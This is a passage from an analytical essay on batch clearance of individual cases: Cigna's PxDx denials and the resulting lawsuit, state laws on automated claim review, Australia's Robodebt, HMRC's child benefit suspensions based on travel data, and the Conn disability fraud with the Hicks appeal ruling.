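The list shows only whether Cigna usually accepts a procedure for a given diagnosis, but the legal question is whether the procedure was necessary for this patient. A Cigna doctor who read the file could change the outcome when the patient's doctor had entered an incomplete diagnosis or had an unusual but good reason for the test. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender, so a conscientious medical director would have had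 to look elsewhere for the patient's circumstances.

A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds supplies the licensed name that state law requires for a refusal on medical grounds, but no medical judgment about any of the 50 patients. The signature may also make patients less inclined to appeal, because they will reasonably assume that the doctor considered their case.

Medical knowledge would be more useful in drawing up the list. Many claims depend on whether a nerve test helps in a particular disease, and specialists could settle that question in a published group decision. If a claim then failed to match the list, the insurer could ask for more information before deciding. According to its motion, Cigna did this with one of the patients who later sued, asking for the medical records behind her claim and closing the claim when they did not arrive. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public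 insurance programmes, make a similar distinction. ProPublica reports that they automatically stop payment of wrongly coded claims but do not automatically reject claims on medical grounds.

If Cigna had to examine each file before refusing, it would probably resume paying many of these bills, because the review could cost as much as the test. That would benefit both patients with good claims and those whose tests were useless. Muney believes PxDx has saved "billions of dollars" and that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care. He gave no breakdown of the savings, and without an error rate it is impossible to tell how much came from refusing to pay for useless tests and how much from refusing patients like van Terheyden.

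### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in federal court in California in July 2023. By the time of Judge Drozd's order in March 2025, six plaintiffs hoped to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. They sued mainly under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires those who run a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interests.

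One part of the order rests on evidence from Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer. She testified in writing that every PxDx refusal produces a particular kind of letter and that three of the six plaintiffs had not received one. Those three offered no evidence in reply, so the judge found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Her case is a reason not to assume that PxDx is behind every unexplained refusal.

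The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. No court has therefore found that Cigna should have paid for any of the treatments in the case. The judge noted that a patient whose insurer applied the wrong standard can sometimes have the claim reprocessed, but these plaintiffs had not asked for that. Reprocessing would have been the natural remedy for a patient who objects that nobody examined her claim, since she may not know whether an examination would have led Cigna to approve it.

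The remaining claims survived because, at this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used the system. Judge Drozd rejected this argument. Even assuming that Cigna was entitled to considerable deference in interpreting the plan, he held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

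For the same reason, he held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule on licensed professionals. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

This ruling goes further on batch clearance than the rulings on the student records, which rested on the lack of a legal ground for termination. Here the alleged breach is the missing examination itself, even if the refusal was medically correct. But the court assumed the allegations were true and decided only what the plan and the statute mean. The plaintiffs still have to prove how Cigna's doctors used PxDx.

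Cigna also argued that ERISA overrode the California rule. Judge Drozd disagreed, because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance. The rule counts as one because it changes the bargain insurers can offer. Californians can no longer get a lower premium by letting someone or something other than a licensed professional make medical decisions. In his view, the rule would also probably lead insurers to pay more claims. His reasoning assumes that individual examination has a cost and that the legislature chose to impose it.

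Abdulhussein Abbas, one of the three remaining plaintiffs, left the case by agreement on 12 August 2026 (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh, whose claim was for a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had injections for a pinched nerve. Rentsch can pursue only the claim that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, because he brought his other claims too late.

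Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed on 24 August. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court for permission to represent a wider group. The parties are sharing witnesses with a second proposed class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court there to dismiss that case, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The documents and testimony could show how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds and whether its doctors ever overrode the program.

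### What the new state laws require

The California rule in *Kisting-Leung* specifies who may refuse care but not what that person must do before doing so. Several states have since passed laws that address software or the review itself.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law does not mention batches, but a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot have considered those things. It covers algorithms and other software tools as well as artificial intelligence, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is only a sorting tool. State regulators may inspect the software.

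Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, comes closest to banning batch denial. It requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgment, and prohibits relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. That covers recommendations from nurses as well as computer programs. The law is less specific than California's about what the doctor must consider, so an insurer might argue that a quick look at the claim form counts as an individual review.

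Texas and Nebraska focus on the automated systems used in reviews. Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, bars insurers' claim reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, and lets the state insurance commissioner audit their use of such systems. Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77, in force since January 2026, prohibits only refusals based solely on an AI-based algorithm. That law may not cover a fixed list like PxDx. Even where it applies, an insurer could argue that a doctor's click means the algorithm was not the sole basis. Judge Drozd's reasoning about the button would count against that argument, but he was interpreting different wording.

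Regulators could check compliance with any of these laws from records that insurers may already keep. Cigna sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they have cleared. A regulator could ask for those numbers, the time each doctor spent, whether the doctor opened the patient's record, and how often the doctor decided to pay a flagged claim. A doctor who refuses 60,000 claims in a month cannot have reviewed them individually, though lower numbers would be weaker evidence. Outside doctors would have to review a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, to find out whether the refusals are right.

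These laws also have limited reach. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to administer the plan. ERISA generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to such plans, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Those patients' protection against batch denial has to come from federal law and the wording of the plan, so Judge Drozd's interpretation of "by a Medical Director" may matter more to them than any state law.

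## Benefit checks scaled up in Australia and the United Kingdom

Cigna's PxDx mostly replaced automatic payment, so few patients lost an individual review of their claims. In two public benefit schemes, however, officials checked cases individually until their departments cut back the checks to process more cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. In 2025 the British tax department, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for nearly 24,000 people because travel records suggested they had left the country.

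### Income mismatches in Australia

Many Australian welfare payments depend on the recipient's self-reported fortnightly earnings. For some years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, officials picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file and asked the recipient to explain the difference. If that failed, the officer could require the employer to supply detailed pay records before any debt was raised.

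The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found five significant departures from this practice. The first it listed, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, was that the department now treated the tax figure as the primary evidence of income. The department could raise a debt based on that figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.

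Recipients also took over the officer's work. They received a gross income figure and a period, which might not be the period they had worked, and had to supply details to contradict it. Otherwise the department automatically raised a debt against them, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty. BTW Media, a news site, reports that recipients had to enter old pay information online or get records from former employers. If they did not, the system could spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year.

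### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a benefit with simplified rules pays A$500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings. The first A$100 earned in a fortnight doesn't affect the payment, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works in a warehouse for 13 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each, and claims nothing. Her job then ends, and she claims for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no earnings and receives A$6,500, all of which she is entitled to.

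Her tax record shows A$26,000 from the warehouse and gives the whole year as the period. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so the system assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight when she was out of work. It then calculates:

- Reduction per fortnight: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850
- With a 10 per cent penalty: A$6,435

She now owes almost everything she received, even though the yearly total and her reports were both correct. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, but the yearly total isn't enough to tell the two people apart, while a few payslips would be. Under the old practice, an officer could have demanded them from the warehouse. The woman has no such power, and the warehouse may have closed. The debt also stands if she has moved house and never sees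 the letter.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to her report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission also found that this practice broke the law. The scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

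Human sign-off would therefore not have saved the scheme. An official who approved each averaged debt would have repeated the same unlawful calculation, much as ICE's staff treated one dismissed charge after another as a loss of status. Robodebt started with a manual stage in 2015, moved online in 2016 and later brought more staff back in, but the government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The woman in the example needed someone to get her payslips, which sign-off alone would not have done.

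### Volumes, debts and compensation

An Australian Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. (A later government spoke of more than 500,000 victims.)

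At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed almost 22 years to get through 433,000 files. The practical argument for automating the work is that the department had too few people to investigate every mismatch, and ignoring the rest would have let some recipients keep money they were not entitled to. But averaging could not identify those recipients. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, which presumably included debts of people it had overpaid.

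The government settled a class action and distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The group's lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) then set out a settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in additional compensation. Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judgment's opening summary includes the phrases "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence".

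*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. That is fewer than a third of the number who had debts raised against them. Anyone who missed the registration deadline of 6 March 2026 gets nothing from this round, so even the remedy depended on people answering a notice. The New Daily put the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts the scheme had raised.

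The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported in March on the conduct of the people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, after an investigation that began in April 2025. According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in 2023, some only in principle. In September 2025 the Attorney-General claimed "significant progress" on them (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice*). The statement is too general to show whether the law now stops an agency from again making recipients disprove its claims against them.

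### The British pilot

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25 through fraud and error, 2 per cent of its spending on the benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, explains that some of this money goes abroad because a parent can claim for a newborn and then have no contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments may continue for years.

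The Home Office, the interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. Some of these details are for people who booked but never flew, so the Home Office advised HMRC not to rely on the data alone to decide where someone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claims, and the Home Office identified 4,262 people whose flights suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, and dropped another 527 who seemed to still have a job in the UK. HMRC stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 people at once and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. It eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

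The National Audit Office considers that the pilot showed the data to be effective, because HMRC's other child benefit checks found only about half of claims ineligible. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them, nearly four in ten. Ministers initially put the number at 933, in a written answer of November 2025 republished in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. HMRC ended the payments of anyone who failed to reply, so an early count probably leaves out some eligible families who had yet to send their evidence or ask for a reconsideration.

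### How the full scheme differed

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Travel records | Flights, past 12 months | Flights, past five years | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| First step | Stop payment and write | Stop payment and write | Write, and stop payment if no reply within a month |
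| First form for travellers to Europe | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |

HMRC dropped the payroll check because it lacked experienced staff. It had planned to use people who had investigated tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The check takes some judgement because payroll records also include items such as occupational pensions, which do not show that someone works in the UK. At a workshop in May 2025, operations and policy staff decided that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, when the family had already lost its payments.

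The government first said, in the written answer that gave the figure of 933, that the check had been "inadvertently omitted". Later that month, Tomlinson (2025), answering as a Treasury minister in *Child Benefit*, said that HMRC had excluded it "in order to streamline the process". In January, Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, added that the decision had been taken at an operational level and that HMRC had apologised. The National Audit Office's account of the workshop supports the later explanation, that staff removed the check deliberately.

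In June 2025, HMRC asked the cross-government board that oversees this kind of data sharing to support a full rollout because of the pilot's results, and the board agreed. The board did not know that HMRC staff had decided a month earlier to drop the payroll check. HMRC had not mentioned it, and no rule required it to. The board therefore judged the scheme on results from a more careful process than the one HMRC was about to use.

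HMRC had not planned the move from 12 months of travel records to five years, and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period increased the risk of flagging absences that ended before the child was born.

HMRC also opened enquiries much faster after the pilot, going from about 85 a week to 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October 2025. By then it had already realised from the rising number of calls that it needed to act, but it did not stop opening new enquiries until the end of the month.

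### How many of the families were eligible

In November 2025, the government still said that HMRC expected most of the suspensions to be correct. In a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 2 September 2026, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases by 27 July, confirming about 14,400 people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. Thus 61 per cent of the people in these cases were entitled to the payments HMRC had stopped.

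In Northern Ireland, the share was 90 per cent, or 744 of 826. Many people there fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody records them. The Home Office's flight data then show a departure and no return.

The missing payroll check explains only part of this. HMRC restored the check in a simplified form at the end of October, and it cleared 5,327 people, a little over a third of those eventually found eligible. Some of the others might also have passed, but they had already proved their eligibility. The check could not have cleared self-employed parents or parents without paid work, because neither group appears in PAYE. The National Audit Office also compared the pilot and the rollout with payroll cases included in both. On that basis, HMRC found 54 per cent of the pilot's matches ineligible and 38 per cent of the rollout's, a gap that the timing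 of the check cannot explain.

HMRC attributes the gap to its decision, after the problems became public, to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 14,400 may not be eligible. HMRC probably also counted some eligible parents as ineligible. Its count of ineligible people fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as reconsiderations came through, and some eligible parents may never have replied. The results therefore depend partly on who had to provide evidence and what they had to prove.

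### What the families had to prove

In its first letter, HMRC told parents that it had stopped their payments and gave them a month to show that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office lists four standard documents: return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a patient summary from a doctor. Parents who had travelled to a European Economic Area country, probably the majority, got a 73-question form that HMRC had not tested.

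A parent who had cancelled a trip because a child fell ill could not provide the first document on that list, which did not exist. She still had to prove that she had not emigrated, though she had never taken the flight. HMRC could have cleared thousands of parents from payroll records it already held, without asking them for anything. As in Robodebt, the department asked citizens for evidence that it could get more easily than they could.

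Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face a "small additional administrational burden". By February 2026 it had handled more than 22,500 calls about the scheme, and by April it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC points out that complaints and compensation have remained low, but claimants also had to prove financial loss or distress to be compensated.

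### HMRC's case for acting at scale

HMRC's main argument for the scheme is financial. From the pilot, it projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect. It also compared the scheme with asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically. That would trouble 6.9 million families, whereas the first rollout reached about one in 300 of them. This is a good reason to use travel data to choose whom to ask.

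The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, though HMRC had expected £128 million in the first year. The delayed payments to eligible families, which HMRC backdated, were small by comparison. If each of the 14,400 families had two children and waited ten weeks, the late payments would total about £6.5 million at 2026–27 rates.

But the savings came from ending the claims of people who were not entitled, and HMRC could have done that without stopping everyone's payments first. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for four more weeks while HMRC waited for their answers would have cost about £1.7 million, less than 3 per cent of the £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. The payroll check would have taken skilled staff time, but it would have spared HMRC thousands of letters and many of the calls. The figures support keeping the check and running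 the scheme more slowly, at least until the experienced staff were available.

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a November 2025 letter in which Marks apologised and promised claimants at least a month to answer before a suspension. When enquiries restarted in March 2026, HMRC opened 50 a week and had a separate team check every case. By then it had also restored the payroll check, cut the standard evidence to tickets and bank statements, and excluded people who travel from Northern Ireland to the Republic.

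HMRC found almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by 27 July to be ineligible. The final share may be higher, because ineligible cases took longest to close in the first rollout. Even so, many of the flagged families are entitled to the benefit. The biggest improvement for them is that they normally keep their money while they answer. This reduces the savings, and Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering using a longer period of travel records, with a safeguard for absences that predate the claim.

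### A debt raised and a payment stopped

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that a member of staff had made each suspension. If so, the British scheme had a human step that Robodebt's automatic debts lacked, so it may not strictly count as batch clearance. But the staff had little to examine, because they no longer checked the payroll record. The remaining checks covered matters such as whether the claimant had died, worked abroad for the Crown or was already under investigation. None of these could show that an ordinary family had come home from a holiday, however long a temporary worker spent on the case.

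The two schemes also did different kinds of harm. At 2026–27 rates, a parent of two loses £44.95 a week from the day child benefit stops, and is likely to notice quickly and call HMRC. In October 2025, those calls, press reports and letters from members of Parliament led HMRC to change its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible.

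A Robodebt notice could concern fortnights from years earlier, for which the recipient might no longer have payslips. If she could not disprove the debt, a collection agency might pursue her for money she had long since spent on rent. Some people went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. This was partly because ministers dismissed the criticism, but also because a wrong debt is harder to correct than a wrong suspension. Disproving the debt can require old evidence, and correcting it can mean refunding months of repayments.

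The British scheme could also produce debts. When HMRC ends a claim, it calculates what it has overpaid and considers recovering it, and some parents told journalists that they had received repayment demands. Because the travel records span five years, a demand can cover payments made years earlier. A parent who never answered the letter could lose her current payments and then owe money for past ones, even though no one had established that she lived abroad.

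## Disability benefits approved and then withdrawn in bulk in Kentucky and West Virginia

ICE, Cigna, HMRC and the Australian government all used lists or formulas to take something away, but approving requests in bulk can also harm the people whose files nobody reads. Between 2006 and 2010, an official in Huntington, West Virginia, approved disability benefits for more than 1,800 clients of one Kentucky lawyer, based on medical forms the lawyer had filled in beforehand. When the Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays these benefits, set out to undo the approvals in 2015, it treated the clients' main medical evidence as fraudulent and did not let them dispute this. Nearly half of them lost their benefits.

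### How a disability claim should proceed

The agency runs two disability schemes, one for people who have paid into it through their work and one for people with little income. In both, the claimant has to show that a physical or mental impairment keeps her from working. If agency staff have refused her claim, usually twice, she can appeal to an administrative law judge. The judge is an agency official who is supposed to review the whole file, which can run to thousands of pages.

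The residual functional capacity form is an important document in the file. A doctor states on it how much the claimant can lift and how long she can sit, stand or walk in a working day, and marks how often she can do each of 22 other activities: never, occasionally, frequently or constantly. The judge then considers whether someone with those limits could do the claimant's old job or any other job in the national economy. Under the agency's rules, the opinion of a doctor who has treated the claimant carries more weight than that of a doctor who examined her once.

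A judge can grant benefits without a hearing if the written evidence is strong enough. The hearing office is supposed to assign cases in rotation, oldest first, so that judges and lawyers can't choose each other.

### The monthly lists

Senate staff investigated the Huntington office for two years. Senator Tom Coburn presented their findings at a hearing in October 2013, recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Social Security Disability Benefits* (2014).

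The lawyer, Eric Conn, had his clients sign a waiver that sent their appeals to a small hearing office near his own, where the Huntington judges sat once a month. One of those judges, David Daugherty, took Conn's cases before the office assigned them, or moved them to his own docket in the computer system. Each month he phoned Conn's firm with the names of the clients he was ready to approve, and said whether he needed evidence of physical or mental impairment. Conn's staff typed the names into what they called "the DB list", after the judge's nickname. The lists from June 2006 to July 2010 contained 1,823 people, or about 36 a month.

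Conn then produced the evidence from 15 versions of the form, completed in advance, which he gave to clients in the order they came through the door. A doctor he paid saw each client and signed the form. Frederic Huffnagle saw up to 35 clients a day in a suite at Conn's office. Nine times out of ten he signed one of the 15 versions, and he gave 97 people exactly the same limitations. There are about 17.6 trillion ways to answer the form's 22 activity questions. Honest forms would match more often than random answers would, because a bad back makes many of the activities difficult at once, but 97 identical forms are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

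Daugherty approved the claims without a hearing. Eleven of Conn's clients later sued the agency, and their cases led to *Hicks et al. v. Comm'r of Soc. Sec* (2018), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. Daugherty had given almost word for word the same explanation in all eleven cases. He wrote that he had "considered all of the evidence" and found one doctor's information the most accurate, changing only the doctor's name. The Secretary of Agriculture in *Morgan* had recited his careful consideration in much the same way.

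Conn paid Daugherty $400 for each favourable decision and paid the doctors up to $650 per client, according to the Seventh Circuit in *Tyler Jaxson v. Andrew Saul* (2020). Conn received over $4.5 million in fees for the people on the lists, or about $2,500 per person.

Daugherty issued a separate decision with written reasons for every claimant, but in practice he cleared the claims in batches, because he had settled the outcomes when he read out the monthly list. The Associated Press' *Social Security judge accused of disability scheme* (2013) reported that the committee's staff concluded he approved claims "in assembly-line fashion".

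### Output targets and complaints

In 2010, Daugherty decided 1,375 cases and approved 1,371 of them. Only two of the agency's more than 1,500 judges produced more. When a colleague asked how he managed so many, he replied, "You are just going to have to learn which corners to cut." If he had worked 250 eight-hour days, he would have had about 87 minutes per case. That is far more than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent, so time per case would not have exposed him. It is still well below the nearly three and a half hours per case allowed by the agency's 2011 and 2012 goal of 2.37 decisions a day.

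The judge's approval rate was a clearer warning. He had refused only four people in a year, although the agency had already twice rejected most of those he approved. But his superiors wanted more decisions. After senators criticised its backlog in 2007, the agency pressed every judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year and encouraged judges to skip hearings when they thought this was justified. The wait for a hearing fell from 514 days to as few as 353 by 2012, and decisions rose by 43 per cent between 2008 and 2012. Huntington became the agency's second most productive office. Its managers and judges received pay rises, and the agency chose its chief judge, Charlie Andrus, to mentor judges elsewhere.

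The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *New Report Finds Abuse of Disability Insurance System* repeats a suggestion that pressure to cut the backlog led to the misconduct. Pressure can make honest reviewers careless too, but the dates don't support it as the main cause here. The surviving lists begin in June 2006, before the backlog plan, and the bribes are enough to explain what Daugherty did. The targets better explain why nobody above him looked into it, because he was one of the agency's best judges on the measure it cared about.

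A claimant who has just won benefits also has no reason to complain or appeal. HMRC noticed its mistakes within weeks because parents telephoned, but here the only people likely to report a problem were the staff who saw the cases being processed.

In 2006, Sarah Carver, a senior case technician, and Jennifer Griffith, who managed the office's docket, reported that Daugherty was taking Conn's cases and rapidly approving them. Coburn said staff repeatedly told Andrus about the practice over ten years, but he never stopped it. After the Wall Street Journal wrote about Daugherty and Conn in May 2011, Andrus suspected that Carver was behind the article. According to Coburn, Andrus and Conn had her followed and filmed on days when she worked from home, hoping to get her dismissed. They never caught her doing anything wrong, and the agency put Andrus on leave when it learned of the surveillance.

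### What the approvals cost

Senate staff estimated that the people on the lists stood to receive $546 million in benefits over their lifetimes, or about $300,000 each. That total includes benefits for some people who were disabled. Senator Carl Levin cautioned that the staff report did not determine whether individual clients were disabled, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *HSGAC Senators Release Social Security Disability Fraud Report*. When other judges later reheard the cases, they found for about 55 per cent of the people whose cases they had completed by 2018. If the other 45 per cent were never eligible, the wrongful awards were worth around $250 million. This rough figure is probably too high, because those judges had to decide without some of the evidence.

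The scheme also harmed clients who really were disabled. A former employee of Conn's swore that once a case was with Daugherty, the firm routinely did not send in the client's medical records, because the judge didn't need them. The official file of a woman who really had a back injury might therefore contain little evidence from her own doctors. Conn kept many of the records himself, and in June 2011 a shredding company billed him for destroying over 26,500 pounds of paper, about 2.65 million sheets. If an honest judge had read her file in 2008, she might have won on good evidence that would still be there, but the scheme left her unable to defend an award that was correct.

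### The redeterminations

The Social Security Act requires the agency to "immediately redetermine" a person's benefits if there is "reason to believe" that the application involved fraud. In the redetermination, the agency must disregard any evidence if there is reason to believe it was fraudulent.

In July 2014, the agency's inspector general, who investigates fraud, gave the agency the names of 1,787 of Conn's former clients but told it not to act yet. He cleared it to proceed on 12 May 2015. Six days later, the agency wrote to about 1,500 of them to say it would disregard all evidence that Conn's firm had submitted from Huffnagle and three other doctors. It had already checked the rest of each file and found that it did not support the award.

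The first check cleared about 250 people, who kept their benefits. Everyone else could submit new evidence about their health at the time of the original award, and then had a hearing before a different judge, with a lawyer if they wanted one. ICE gave the students on its lists nothing comparable. The agency examined each person's disability individually but made one finding for the whole group, that the four doctors' evidence was tainted by fraud. The new judges could not reconsider that finding, whatever the claimant told them.

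That finding may have decided Amy Jo Hicks's case. Bradley Adkins, a psychologist and one of the four, had reported examining her for three and a half hours and measuring her IQ at 69. Her file contained no other IQ test. Without his report, the new judge concluded that her mental impairment caused only "mild" limitation and ended her benefits. She moved into a camper without a bathroom, and the agency told her she owed it $62,000.

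The inspector general had said only that Conn submitted pre-filled capacity forms, but the agency also excluded the examination reports and test results that came with them. It may have been right to do so in Hicks's case. In a statement attached to his later plea agreement, Conn admitted that Adkins had exaggerated the length of his examinations and estimated IQs without testing properly. But the agency had not excluded Adkins's report for those reasons, and Hicks had no chance to describe her examination.

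### The ruling in *Hicks*

On 21 November 2018, the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the eleven claimants. Judge Karen Nelson Moore wrote that when the government relies on a factual claim to take something from a person, due process entitles that person to know the basis for the claim and to have a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker. These rights apply to preliminary findings as well as the final one. Hicks was able to argue that she was disabled, but not to defend the only evidence likely to prove it.

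The agency relied on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about the same disability benefits. It requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Moore held that this weighing determines how much procedure a person gets beyond a minimum, and that no burden on the government can eliminate that minimum. She thought the claimants would also win on the weighing, partly because the agency had excluded so much more than the inspector general had identified.

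The agency also compared its rule to the military's ban on polygraph evidence, which the Supreme Court had upheld. Moore answered that the ban covered a type of evidence, whereas the agency had decided that these particular people's records were fraudulent. She cited *Londoner*, the Denver paving case, for the principle that such a finding requires a hearing.

The claimants lost two other arguments. The court held that the agency could redetermine benefits on suspicion of fraud, without first proving it. It also held that the agency had broken its duty to act "immediately", since staff had warned it in 2006, but that the delay did not bar it from acting in 2015. The agency could still reject fraudulent reports, provided it gave some factual basis for calling a report fraudulent and let the claimant respond.

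### The argument that hearings would be unworkable

Judge John Rogers dissented, arguing that the claimants had a right to benefits for which they were eligible, but no right to avoid a review or to use a particular piece of evidence. He called the two internal reviews, the help with gathering records and the individual hearings "a lot of process."

He also doubted that a chance to contest the fraud would change many results. The excluded reports came from doctors who had seen the patient once, so an honest judge would have given them little weight. The statute required only "reason to believe" that fraud was involved, and the conspiracy provided that for every report the four doctors had signed for Conn. The claimants were victims who probably did not know whether anyone had faked their forms. He thought a claimant in Hicks's position could take a new IQ test, since intelligence changes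 little over a lifetime.

Rogers weighed this small gain against the burden of holding the hearings. The agency argued that inspectors would have to testify and face cross-examination by claimants in more than 1,500 hearings, which it called "extraordinarily burdensome" and a risk to criminal investigations. Rogers added that the hearings would take time from investigating other frauds and money from deserving claimants. Congress had created the fast procedure in 1994 because the older one was too cumbersome for large frauds.

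Much of this is persuasive for the capacity forms, since a client could add little if Conn filled them in before she arrived. It is less persuasive for the examinations. A claimant knows whether she spent three hours or ten minutes with a psychologist and whether he gave her a test, so she may be the best witness available on those points, even if she knows nothing about her lawyer's paperwork.

Rogers wrote that the only remotely individual part of the fraud finding was compiling a list of people whose files contained one of the reports. He meant this as a defence, because a blanket rule needs no individual hearings. It also confirms that nobody had checked whether the fraud extended to any particular claimant's examination.

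The agency already allowed objections in similar cases, which weakens the statute as a defence. Under its manual, a claimant could object if the agency's own staff suspected fraud, and the judge would address the objection in the decision. If the suspicion came from the inspector general or other investigators, however, the judge had no discretion. The same statute governed both situations, so it cannot have prevented the agency from listening to Conn's clients. Moore called the distinction arbitrary because it depended on who happened to investigate the claimant's lawyer. The agency could lawfully have delayed the reviews if a prosecutor had certified in writing that they would jeopardise a criminal case, but it never obtained such a certificate.

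The extra work would also have depended on the procedure, which the court left open. The agency was already holding a hearing for each of these people. It could have invited arguments about the pre-filled forms, decided that question once for the whole group, and published the evidence. Each judge would then have needed to ask only about the claimant's own examination, and those questions might have taken a few minutes. Moore made a similar point when she noted the economies of scale in handling a fraud orchestrated by one person.

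The two judges also disagreed about the harm. Rogers pointed out that claimants could apply again, and that five of the seven plaintiffs who had reapplied succeeded. Claimants could also ask the agency not to reclaim past benefits, and it had agreed for 98 per cent of Conn's clients who asked. Moore replied that these applications were themselves a burden and that the agency had refused a blanket waiver. If the clients who had not asked were similar to those who had, a blanket waiver would have been a batch decision with few mistakes. This is relevant to the proposal to allow batches only when they favour the individual.

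### Later appeals and the claimants since

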